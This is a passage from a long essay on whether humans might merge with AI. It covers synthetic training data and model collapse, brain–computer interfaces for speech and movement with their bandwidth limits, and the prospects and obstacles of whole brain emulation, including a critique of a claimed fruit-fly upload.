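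Training data generated by a model doesn't always need exact checking. Some of the evidence comes from Dettmers, the sceptic about hardware, in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026). Starting with 32 GPUs, his team pointed a model at a random function in working code and told it there was a bug nearby, although there usually wasn't one. The model would find and fix something, such as a missing check or unclear code, then describe the problem and try to fix the original code again from that description. The team compared the two sets of changes line by line, without running any tests. Dettmers reports that, on a particular company's code, a smaller model trained on such data could match or beat the model that produced the data. This success is narrow, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that training data must come from people.

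It is harder to see how the approach would work where results are slow or expensive to check. A program can test a change to training code in minutes, while a biologist may wait months to learn whether a drug candidate works, and the result may be ambiguous. Chan and colleagues therefore expect data to constrain some fields much more than others. Dettmers similarly says that robots' performance improves with data much as language models' does, but that data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. These limits are less of an obstacle to recursive self-improvement, since much AI research is quick to test.

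Critics of synthetic data often cite model collapse, the gradual deterioration of models trained on the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement for the entire data set, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Errors accumulated. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

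The main cause is that rare things disappear from the data. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of the original text, and each model generates a thousand words to train the next. The chance that the word is missing from a sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The next model then has no examples of it and can't bring it back. Larger samples slow the loss, but over many generations the data still drift towards what is most common.

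Shumailov's group also ran a version in which each generation kept 10% of the original data, and the deterioration was much milder. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, tested the effect of keeping all the old data and adding the synthetic data to it. They trained small language models on children's stories and ran similar tests with images and molecules. Errors grew when each generation's data replaced the previous data, but not when the data accumulated.

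For a simple linear model they could prove why. If each generation replaces the data, it adds the same amount of error, so the error after *n* generations is *n* times as large. If the data accumulate, the *n*th generation supplies only about 1/*n* of the total, and the error it adds shrinks as 1/*n*². The total can then never exceed

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the original error, however many generations follow.

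Developers can avoid the mistake in the first experiment, because they have no reason to throw away the human text they already have. Filtering also helps, because a program that rejects wrong answers adds information that the model's output lacks. Model collapse remains a danger for anyone who collects new text from a web full of unlabelled AI writing. Keeping old data also doesn't provide knowledge of events or discoveries that nobody has written about.

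The shortage of text is therefore unlikely to stop AI progress. It mostly raises costs in fields where results can be checked easily and reliably, because developers can buy more computation instead. It will probably slow progress in fields where only people or slow experiments can judge the results, unless skills learned on checkable tasks transfer.

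## Connecting brains to software

People already work with software through keyboards, screens and speech. Kurzweil and Vinge imagined a link so direct that person and program would think as one. The usual candidate for this link is a brain–computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or does both. These devices now read attempted speech and movement well enough for paralysed people to use them every day. They are much worse at sending information into the brain, and reading brain signals faster probably would not be enough to bring anyone close to a merger.

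### From electrodes to sentences

When someone tries to speak, neurons in the motor cortex send commands to the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. In people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, these commands stop arriving, but the cortex still produces them, and a speech interface can pick them up there.

Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford published an influential design in 2023. It has four stages:

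1. Surgeons insert arrays of needle-like electrodes into the part of the cortex that controls speech. Each electrode picks up brief voltage spikes from the neurons nearest to it.
2. A computer measures the activity at each electrode every 20 milliseconds. With 128 electrodes, that gives at least 6,400 numbers a second.
3. A decoder, which is a neural network, turns these numbers into a probability for each of the 39 phonemes (speech sounds) of English, about twelve times a second.
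4. A language model looks for the sentence that best fits both the phonemes and ordinary English. The program then displays the sentence or reads it aloud.

Researchers train the decoder by showing the participant sentences and asking her to try to say them, so they know which phonemes the signals should correspond to. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, uses a similar method. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes how its engineers calibrated the system for Kenneth Shock, a man with ALS who received his implant in January 2026. He first spoke the sentences aloud, then mouthed them silently, and finally produced them without moving.

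### How much the language model adds

The program in the last stage chooses the sentence *W* with the highest value of

log P(*signals* | *W*) + α log P(*W*).

The first term measures how well the brain signals fit the sentence, and the second how likely the sentence is in ordinary English. The number α sets the second term's weight. Suppose the signals fit "I want to go to bad" twice as well as "I want to go to bed", but the language model assigns "bed" a thousand times the probability. With α at 1, the combined odds favor "bed" by 500 to 1, so the program prints it. This is usually what the speaker meant. But if she wanted to say an unusual surname, the same weighting could make the program replace it with a common word.

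In Willett's experiment, 19.7% of the phonemes were wrong before the language model corrected them, according to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026). If such errors were independent, a four-phoneme word would be entirely right only 42% of the time. After correction, about 76% of words were right with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and about 91% with a vocabulary of 50.

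In *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026) used no separate language model. Their decoder got 23.8% of characters wrong for one participant with ALS, and its most common mistake was putting word breaks in the wrong place.

Information theory gives another way to divide the credit. A random string of letters and spaces carries about 4.75 bits per character (log₂ 27). English carries only about one bit per character for a reader who knows the language and has seen the preceding text, so the speaker has to supply roughly a fifth of the information and the regularities of English supply the rest. Human listeners rely on the same regularities in a noisy room, so it is legitimate for a decoder to use them too.

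Software that decodes speech from brain signals can produce fluent text that the speaker never intended. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, warn that when a decoder is designed to identify words or meanings directly, the language model's predictions can outweigh the evidence from the brain. In 2024 Hyejeong Jo and colleagues tested several published models designed to turn EEG (electrical signals recorded from the scalp) into text. The models scored about as well on random noise as on brain signals. Implanted speech decoders plainly do better, since their users hold conversations with them, but fluent output alone is not evidence that a device has decoded what its user meant to say.

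### The best results so far

The most impressive long-term result comes from one man with ALS, who has 256 electrodes in his speech cortex. Nicholas Card and colleagues followed him for nearly two years as he used an interface with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours and communicated at 56 words a minute. When copying sentences from a screen, he got 99.2% of the words right. In his own conversations, where only he knew what he had meant, he rated about 92% of sentences as at least mostly correct.

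That is a large improvement on Willett's 76%, though English speakers normally talk two or three times as fast. A group in California has worked on reducing the delay instead. In 2025 it published a system that uses electrodes on the surface of the brain and starts to produce a synthetic voice about a second after a woman paralysed by a stroke tries to speak. She reached 47.5 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, but each test sentence had appeared about seven times in the training data, so new sentences would probably be harder.

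Neuralink has reported more on movement than on speech. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* collects the company's own figures, which include 21 participants by late January 2026 and typing at up to 40 words a minute. To type, participants imagine moving ten fingers, each of which stands for a letter. For cursors, researchers usually have people click on targets in a grid of *N* squares and calculate

bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds.

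On a 32 × 32 grid, one correct click per second is about 10 bits per second. Neuralink says that an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second, and that one participant passed 10 in his first week.

Keeping the signal has been difficult. Some of the implant's electrode threads pulled out of the first patient's brain within weeks, and the company had to rewrite its software to restore his control of the cursor. The company says later changes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants. No health authority has approved the implant for general use.

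Neuralink has demonstrated its speech system but released little data on it. Clubic's *Je parle avec mon esprit !* reports that Shock's system takes a few seconds to produce his words and still makes mistakes. In November 2026 the company connected a participant's implant to telephone calls and to the AI agent Grok. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that only one person has tested these functions and that Neuralink has published no figures on their speed or accuracy. The participant dictates an instruction and the agent follows it, as it would if he had typed. This is extremely valuable for someone who can't speak or type. Chip.pl's headline describes it as joining a human brain to AI, but it is no closer to a merger than a voice assistant is.

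Most of these systems decode attempts to move or speak. Erin Kunz and colleagues showed in 2025 that the motor cortex also contains traces of inner speech. Four participants silently imagined sentences they had been given, and the decoder got up to 74% of the words right with a large vocabulary. Its output for open-ended thoughts was mostly nonsense.

Devices outside the skull are much less accurate. In 2025 Jarod Lévy and colleagues at Meta recorded the brain activity of 35 healthy volunteers while they typed sentences they had memorised. Using data from a scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields, a decoder got 32% of characters wrong on average, and 19% for the best participant. With EEG, it got 67% wrong. The volunteers were actually moving their fingers, and the scanner needs a magnetically shielded room, so this is still far from a headset for typing by thought.

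### Ten bits a second

Musk has said that Neuralink's long-term purpose is to let people live in symbiosis with AI, because fingers are too slow a way to communicate with it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, whichever part of the body produces it, and argue that fingers are therefore not the problem.

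A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so ten bits pick out one possibility from 1,024. Zheng and Meister take the example of an expert typist who types 120 words a minute:

120 words × 5 characters ÷ 60 seconds × 1 bit per character = 10 bits a second.

The estimate uses one bit per character because English is so predictable. Counting the keys instead would give a much higher figure, but typists slow down drastically when they copy random letters. In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister put the result another way, saying that what the typist produces in the next second could be any of about a thousand different strings of letters.

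Other activities give similar figures. Some competitors study a Rubik's cube for a few seconds and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds, so he took in about 11.8 bits a second. If slow hands were the bottleneck, he should have taken in information much faster than people do in tasks that rely on movement, because he hardly used his hands during the inspection.

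Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, agrees about the limit on conscious thought, and told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". Neuralink's results fit the prediction. Its best published cursor control, using about a thousand electrodes in the cortex, is roughly as good as a hand on a mouse.

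The figure of ten bits a second is approximate. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 for choosing between responses to as much as 50 for recognising objects. It gives 39 for speech, although they calculate only 13 for a narrator reading at 160 words a minute. The study behind the figure of 39 predicted each syllable only from the one before it, so much of what it counted as information could have been predicted from a longer context. Even a limit of 50 bits a second would be a serious problem for anyone who hopes to communicate thousands of times faster.

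A more substantial objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought, but not for the unconscious control of movement. A person crossing a stream on wet stones makes constant small corrections that a count of decisions leaves out.

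In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle estimates the information rate of body movement. He takes 14 major groups of joints, gives each ten possible positions and samples them ten times a second, which gives 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits a second. This calculation treats every combination of positions as equally likely, but people who are walking move their joints in very predictable ways, so the true figure must be lower. It may still be well above ten bits a second, which would matter for controlling a robotic body but not much for exchanging ideas with software.

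Angle runs Paradromics, which makes high-capacity implants, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but he is right that a low rate of decisions does not mean a crude device is enough. A speed camera needs a sharp image to read a number plate, even though the plate contains only a few characters. Likewise, an implant may need to record from thousands of neurons to recover 10 bits a second reliably.

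His company's own record illustrates why a device's capacity is a poor guide to the speed of thought. In *SONIC*, a Paradromics preprint, researchers played rapid sequences of tones to sheep and recovered more than 200 bits a second from the auditory cortex, which is more than speech contains. But the researchers chose the tones, and the electrodes only picked up what the sheep heard. Nobody has shown that a sheep or a person can deliberately produce information at that rate.

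People may have a faster stream of thought that never reaches behaviour. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, calls this an open empirical question, but adds that an interface could not simply transmit whatever it detected. A word may become active in the brain while the speaker is still deciding between several, or because she has just read it on a sign. A device that sent everything would therefore not convey what she meant to say, while one that sent only what she had chosen and confirmed would be limited by how fast she could choose.

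The ten-bit argument is strong against Musk's case for faster communication but weaker against the kind of merger Kurzweil wants, because bits per second measure how many alternatives a person chooses between, not how good the choices are. In a chess position with about 30 legal moves, a grandmaster and a beginner both make a choice of about five bits. The grandmaster's advantage comes from processing inside the brain, where there is plenty of capacity. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, and some 200 million nerve fibres join the brain's two halves. Artificial cortex might improve a person's decisions without making them any faster, but it would have to send signals into the brain as well as read them, through a very large number of connections.

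### Sending information into the brain

Electrodes can stimulate neurons as well as record from them, and people can feel the result. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh had a paralysed man control a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. When the robot's fingers touched something, other electrodes stimulated the brain area that normally receives signals from his hand. With this feedback, his median time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds. In 2025 another group, including some of the same researchers, made two participants feel edges and movement across the skin by stimulating through several electrodes in patterns.

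Implants for vision have progressed less. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported on a blind woman who had 96 electrodes in her visual cortex for six months. Stimulation made her see spots of light, and she learned to recognise some letters. Neuralink's vision implant, Blindsight, is supposed to do much better, but according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*, the company has not yet implanted it in a person and has published results only from monkeys.

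Implants in the eye are more advanced. In October 2025 Frank Holz and colleagues published a trial of a newer chip for people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Of the 32 participants who completed a year, 26 could read appreciably smaller letters than before, with the help of a camera and magnification. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that eye implants had been a complete failure, since every patient was still legally blind after decades of work, but the trial means that verdict needs revising.

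The oldest success is the cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve. More than a million people have received one, and only about 20 electrodes are enough for many of them to follow a telephone conversation. It works partly because the inner ear arranges sounds in order of pitch, so engineers know roughly what each electrode should convey. The user's brain then spends months learning to interpret the crude signal.

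Engineers have no comparable map of where to write an idea in the brain, which is the main reason sending information to the brain lags behind reading from it. To train a speech decoder, researchers need only examples of brain signals paired with sentences, and the network can find the relationship without anyone understanding it. To make someone think of a particular sentence, they would have to know which neurons to activate and when, and those would differ from one person to the next. The tools are also imprecise. Current from an electrode spreads to many cells, including fibres that are only passing through, and too much of it can damage tissue or cause a seizure. A decoder can average out noise from neurons it doesn't need, but stimulating the wrong neurons changes what the person feels.

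Even a perfect transmitter would not make learning instantaneous. By Zheng and Meister's measure, a book of 100,000 words contains about 500,000 bits, which a fast link could deliver in under a second. Reading it takes about seven hours, because the reader has to understand the text and connect it to what she already knows. Nobody knows how to produce the resulting changes in the brain directly.

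Jiang thinks physical skills present a more basic obstacle than a lack of knowledge, because a pattern copied from one pianist's cortex would have to suit another person's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes. He thinks stimulation might speed up practice but could not replace it. He leaves open whether facts and abstract concepts are different.

### Millions of connections

Kurzweil wants to extend the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, with artificial layers that run on computers in the cloud. He thinks this would take millions of simultaneous connections. Today's implants have far fewer. Synchron's device has 16 electrodes and sits in a blood vessel, so surgeons don't have to open the skull, but Khajehnejad and colleagues note that this placement reduces signal strength and precision. Paradromics' implant has 421 electrodes. Neuralink's implant and Precision Neuroscience's,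 a thin film laid on the surface of the brain, each have 1,024, whereas the human neocortex contains about 16 billion neurons.

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from 1,024 electrodes to a million would take ten doublings, or about 70 years. Reaching ten million would take more than 90 years, while Kurzweil expects brains to be connected to software in the 2030s.

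Progress could speed up now that companies are investing heavily. In 2025 Neuralink said it planned more than 25,000 channels per implant by 2028, which would bring it within a factor of 40 of the first million. Its forecasts deserve some scepticism, since Musk said in 2024 that a thousand people would have the implant by 2026. Electrode counts can also be misleading. A chip that Columbia University and its partners presented in 2025 has 65,536 electrodes but can record from only 1,024 at a time.

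Several companies hope to avoid electrodes. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, raised $252 million in January 2026 from OpenAI and others, according to Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026). It wants to communicate with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, and Inc. Russia reports that the company aims to reach billions of neurons. In 2017, Altman guessed that humans and machines would merge sometime between 2025 and 2075.

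Ultrasound can cover a large part of the brain, but it detects neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood flow. Blood flow responds to a burst of activity over a second or more, long enough for a speaker to say two or three words. The skull also distorts the sound. Two of Merge's founders, Sumner Norman and Mikhail Shapiro, helped to show in 2021 that ultrasound could predict which way a monkey was about to move, but they had first removed a piece of its skull. The molecules Merge plans to use are meant to give a more direct signal, but the company has not yet shown that they do so in people. Another start-up, Bridge Neurotech, is also trying to read the brain by ultrasound without surgery. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that Bridge has raised $13.5 million and will license existing ultrasound chips.

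Kurzweil has joined Subsense as an adviser. The company proposes that people inhale nanoparticles, which would travel from the nose into the brain and exchange signals with a cap full of magnetic coils. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Subsense is still experimenting on mice and that the cap it exhibited was a mock-up that didn't work.

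His older proposal relies on tiny robots, or nanobots, in the brain's capillaries, which are only 5 to 10 micrometres wide. In 2025 researchers at Cornell University described one of the smallest wireless devices to record from a living brain. It is about 300 micrometres long and 70 wide, so it would have to be roughly ten times narrower to fit in a capillary. It also can't steer or travel. A smaller device would have less room to collect power, and so less power to send a signal out through the tissue.

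Heat would be a problem even if such robots existed. Ten million of them using ten microwatts each would release 100 watts inside a brain that normally runs on 20. Engineers would have to cut the power per robot at least a hundredfold, to a total of one watt or less, and even that heat would have to be spread carefully through the brain.

A 2025 experiment at MIT is probably the closest anyone has come to Kurzweil's idea. Deblina Sarkar and colleagues attached light-powered electronic devices about the size of a cell to immune cells and injected them into the blood of mice. The immune cells carried the devices to an inflamed spot in the brain, where they stimulated nearby neurons. This makes delivery through the bloodstream more plausible. But the devices did not record anything or communicate with one another, and they gathered where there was inflammation. A cortex-wide network would need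 devices that can do both and that spread across the cortex, and nobody has demonstrated a way to achieve this.

### Implants that lead to better implants

A merger of brains and software might in principle produce an intelligence explosion even without human-level AI. If implants made engineers more intelligent, those engineers could design better implants, which would make their successors more intelligent still.

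No implant has made a healthy engineer better at engineering, so the first step is missing. Nearly all the results restore something that illness or injury has taken away. The best evidence for enhancement comes from memory. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded from electrodes that epilepsy patients already had in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. They identified each patient's pattern of activity during successful memorisation, then stimulated the hippocampus with that pattern. Scores on a picture-memory test rose by about 35%. The result is striking, but the study had few patients, many people with epilepsy have poor memories to begin with, and designing an implant takes much more than remembering pictures.

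Faster output would help engineers even less. An engineer who spends a day working out why an electrode corrodes is seldom slowed down by her typing. She might benefit from better memory or attention, or from seeing connections that she now misses, but these would need the kind of input that nobody can yet provide.

The loop would also be slow. Musk and his co-founders started Neuralink in 2016, and the first patient received an implant in January 2024. Two years later, 21 people had received one. Surgeons can't replace a device in someone's cortex as easily as a company updates a program, and regulators will want to know how each new version behaves over several years. A generous assumption is that each generation of implants would make engineers 20% more productive and take only five years to develop. After four generations, or twenty years, engineers would be about twice as productive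 (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). If each generation were also harder to design than the last, they would need part of that gain just to maintain the pace.

AI could shorten the work of designing implants, and it already does much of the decoding of brain signals. It might also find a way to write to the brain that people have missed. But then better AI would be driving the improvement, and an engineer without an implant could use the same AI from a keyboard. For implants to sustain their own loop of improvement, they would have to give engineers who have them a large enough advantage over those who don't to outweigh the years of surgery and testing.

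## Running a human mind as software

An implant leaves a person's own brain doing most of the thinking. The other kind of merger would run the mind as a program, without the brain. Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain cell by cell and simulate its activity. A learned copy would instead be a model trained on what someone has said, written or chosen until it responded as they would.

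*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. Whether either would be conscious, or the same person, is a separate question from whether anybody can build it.

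### From a brain to a program

To emulate a brain, researchers would have to scan it, trace its wiring, work out how each cell and synapse behaves, run the resulting model on a computer and check it against the original. They have made the most progress with small animals. The table gives the amount of raw image data at a resolution of 10 nanometres (a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre). Each unit, from terabytes up to zettabytes, is a thousand times the one before.

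| | Neurons | Raw image data |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 4–12 terabytes |
| Fruit fly brain | about 139,000 | 80 terabytes |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | about 120,000 | 2 petabytes |
| Whole mouse brain | about 70 million | 1 exabyte |
| Human brain | about 86 billion | 2–2.8 zettabytes |

Scanning destroys the brain because technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels (three-dimensional pixels), which fill 2 petabytes at two bytes each. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

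Compression by machine learning makes storage less of a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues report compression of up to 128-fold, which would shrink the human data to about 22 exabytes. That would fill some 730,000 hard drives of 30 terabytes, which a large cloud company could buy. Time is a bigger obstacle. The microscopes that imaged the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex took almost six months, and at that pace they would need around 600,000 years for a human brain. A human scan therefore needs a faster technique as well as many more machines. One candidate is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until the synapses are visible under a light microscope. Researchers have used it to image whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes could, though at lower resolution.

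Tracing the wiring depends most on machine learning. A neural network identifies which voxels belong to the same cell and follows each cell from slice to slice. Where a membrane is faint or a slice is damaged, the network may fuse two neurons or split one, and a single false join can attach a whole branch to the wrong cell. People must then find and correct these errors. In 2018, tracing one fly neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of human work. Automation cut that to about 19 minutes for the FlyWire consortium, which published the connectome of an adult fly brain in 2024. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) reports that this connectome has 139,255 neurons and about 54.5 million synapses. Proofreading it still took 33 person-years. A human brain has about 620,000 times as many neurons, so proofreading its connectome at the same rate would take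 about 20 million person-years.

The newest software makes far fewer errors, and forecasts of cheap connectomes assume that error rates will keep falling. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron cost $16,500 to map in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would cut the total to $86 billion. That seems optimistic for people, whose neurons are much longer and more branched than a larval zebrafish's. In the one cubic millimetre of human cortex imaged at this resolution, researchers had fully proofread only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

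The finished maps are also less exact than the neuron counts suggest. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that two reconstructions of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing can differ about as much as two flies do. These differences are enough to break models trained on the wiring. Such errors would matter little to someone studying flies in general, but they would hide the individual differences that anyone copying a particular person needs to preserve.

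The third stage is to work out how the cells behave. An electron microscope image shows where a synapse is and how large it is, but it doesn't directly show whether the synapse excites or inhibits the next cell, how strongly it does so, or how hormones and other chemicals change its effect. Machine learning can recover some of this information. In 2024 Nils Eckstein and colleagues trained a neural network model to use a fly synapse's appearance to identify the chemical it releases, and the model was right for 87% of synapses and 94% of neurons. Most of the rest has to come from recordings of living brains.

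Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, and in mice they reach about a million neurons, or roughly 1%. Zanichelli and colleagues consider mapping a mammal's brain hard but not fundamentally limited, because researchers can take as long as they need to image dead tissue. They are much less hopeful about recording all the activity in a living brain. They propose learning how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then inferring function from structure in mammals. This is sensible, but nobody knows how well findings from flies will apply to people.

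Running the model may be easier than getting the data for it. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a simulation of a male fly's 166,700 neurons on a single chip. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. If human neurons needed the same, a whole brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which would fit in the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra processors. The largest AI data centres have many more. But the estimate assumes very simple neurons and leaves out the time processors would spend exchanging signals. If the behaviour of individual molecules mattered, the memory needed would be vastly larger.

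The start-up Eon Systems hopes that uploaded people could keep up with AI. In its *Announcement* (2026), the company observes that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. That doesn't make a simulated brain a billion times faster than a real one, because each neuron takes many operations to simulate. By the same estimates for a mouse, simulating one second of a neuron's activity takes between 300,000 and 4 million arithmetic operations, and the processors must also send the results to thousands of other neurons. An emulation might still think faster than a person, but how much faster would depend more on memory and connections than on transistor speed.

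The last stage, checking the emulation, has no agreed standard, though Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, has called for one. Researchers can compare a model's activity with recordings withheld from its training, or stimulate the same neuron in the model and the animal and see whether the effects match. These checks are possible in flies because researchers can always test more flies. A person would not survive the scan, so every comparison would have to use recordings made beforehand.

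### What a wiring map leaves out

Biologists have had a map of the roundworm's nervous system since 1986, though the first one combined parts of several worms. Michael Hendricks, a McGill University neurobiologist who studies these worms, used them to argue against uploading in a 2015 essay for *MIT Technology Review*. He reasoned that if any brain could be uploaded, the roundworm's should be, yet a static map of its connections lacks most of the information needed to simulate it.

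Worm models have improved since then. In 2024 a Chinese group released BAAIWorm, which simulates 136 of the neurons in detail, along with the worm's body and surroundings. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. But unlike real worms, it doesn't sleep, search for mates or learn which smells mean food.

The map is not enough, partly because neurons also communicate without synapses. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs, and the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides, the largest family of these chemicals. They also report that 40% to 50%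 of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Some of these differences may be unimportant, but nobody yet knows which.

Work on flies has been more encouraging for people who hope to infer behaviour from wiring. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working model of the brain. The voltage *V* of each neuron follows a simple rule,

τ d*V*/d*t* = *V*₀ − *V* + *I*,

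so it drifts back towards a resting value *V*₀ at a speed set by τ, unless input *I* from other neurons pushes it away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and *V* resets. The firing changes the input to each connected neuron by *W* × *n*, where *n* is the number of synapses between the two, with a plus sign for an excitatory neuron and a minus sign for an inhibitory one.

The group fitted only *W*, a single number for the whole brain. They chose it so that activating the neurons that taste sugar produced a strong response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The rest of the model came from the map, the predicted transmitters and earlier measurements. The model agreed with experiments in 91% of 164 tests, which is remarkable for a model that treats every neuron alike. But most of the tests concerned feeding and grooming, where signals pass fairly directly from a sense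 organ to a muscle. The model also leaves out hunger and learning, and its neurons are inactive until someone stimulates them.

Circuits in which neurons feed back onto one another are harder to predict. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the problem in 2025 using artificial networks, about which they could know everything. They used one network to stand in for the brain, then gave other networks the same connections but left the properties of the individual cells to be fitted. The shared connections often did little to constrain the networks' activity. When the fitted networks also had to match recordings from a small subset of neurons, the activity of the remaining neurons usually matched too.

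This result gives some support to each side. A connectome alone may be compatible with many patterns of activity, as Hendricks maintains, but researchers might not have to record everything to choose between them. They would, however, have to record from the same brain they later scan. Zanichelli and colleagues say that such paired data are exceptionally rare even for animals.

Some of the missing details may not matter. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Over 400,000 of them produced a realistic rhythm, even though their cells and synapses had widely different properties. An emulator could therefore reproduce ordinary behaviour even if many of its values were wrong. But two circuits with the same normal rhythm can respond differently to heat or a drug. And if a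 person's memories depend on the exact strengths of her synapses, a model with the wrong strengths might behave like a normal person but not like her.

*A connectome is not enough*, by Scheffer and Meinertzhagen, lists 15 areas besides wiring that researchers would need to study to understand the fly's brain, ranging from biochemistry to the behaviour of the whole animal. All of them could in principle be measured, but the list suggests that most of the work would remain after the connectome was mapped.

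Other researchers train a network on recorded neural activity, without a map, to predict what neurons will do next. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one such attempt, by Quilee Simeon and colleagues, that used recordings from 284 worms. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Judging by how much the group's predictions improved with more data, predicting two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. For mice, Eric Wang and colleagues trained a model in 2025 on the activity of the visual cortex while the animals watched films. With a little extra data from a new mouse, it predicted how that mouse's neurons would respond, even to kinds of images it had not been trained on. Such models are very useful for studying vision, but they can learn only what shows up during the recording, and most of what a person remembers would not show up in any recording of practical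 length.

### The fly of March 2026

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, the chief executive of Eon Systems, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom itself and eating, next to a picture of its flickering brain. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the emulation covered more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

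Two days later, Eon Systems explained in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that it had combined existing models. It used the brain model of Shiu, who now works at the company, and the body from NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation based on X-ray scans of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds the program converted events such as tasting sugar into activity in the matching sensory neurons, updated the brain, read a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, and moved the body accordingly.

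Those commands were very simple. One pair of neurons stood for steering, another for walking speed, and others for grooming and feeding. Controllers that could already produce walking then moved the legs. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that about 15,000 neurons in a real fly's nerve cord do that work, and Eon's model had none of them. The same article suggests replacing the brain with a short script that grooms when there is dust, feeds when there is sugar and otherwise walks forward. With that script, the video would have looked much the same, so it is very weak evidence that the company had copied the brain.

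Eon Systems was open about most of this. The company said it had chosen some of the links between brain and body by hand, that the visual activity in the video was "somewhat decorative", and that learning and internal states such as hunger were largely missing. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu accepts the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and says he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg has defended the word "upload" by saying there are different levels of uploading. Nobody called Shiu's brain model an upload in 2024, although by that definition it was already a partial one.

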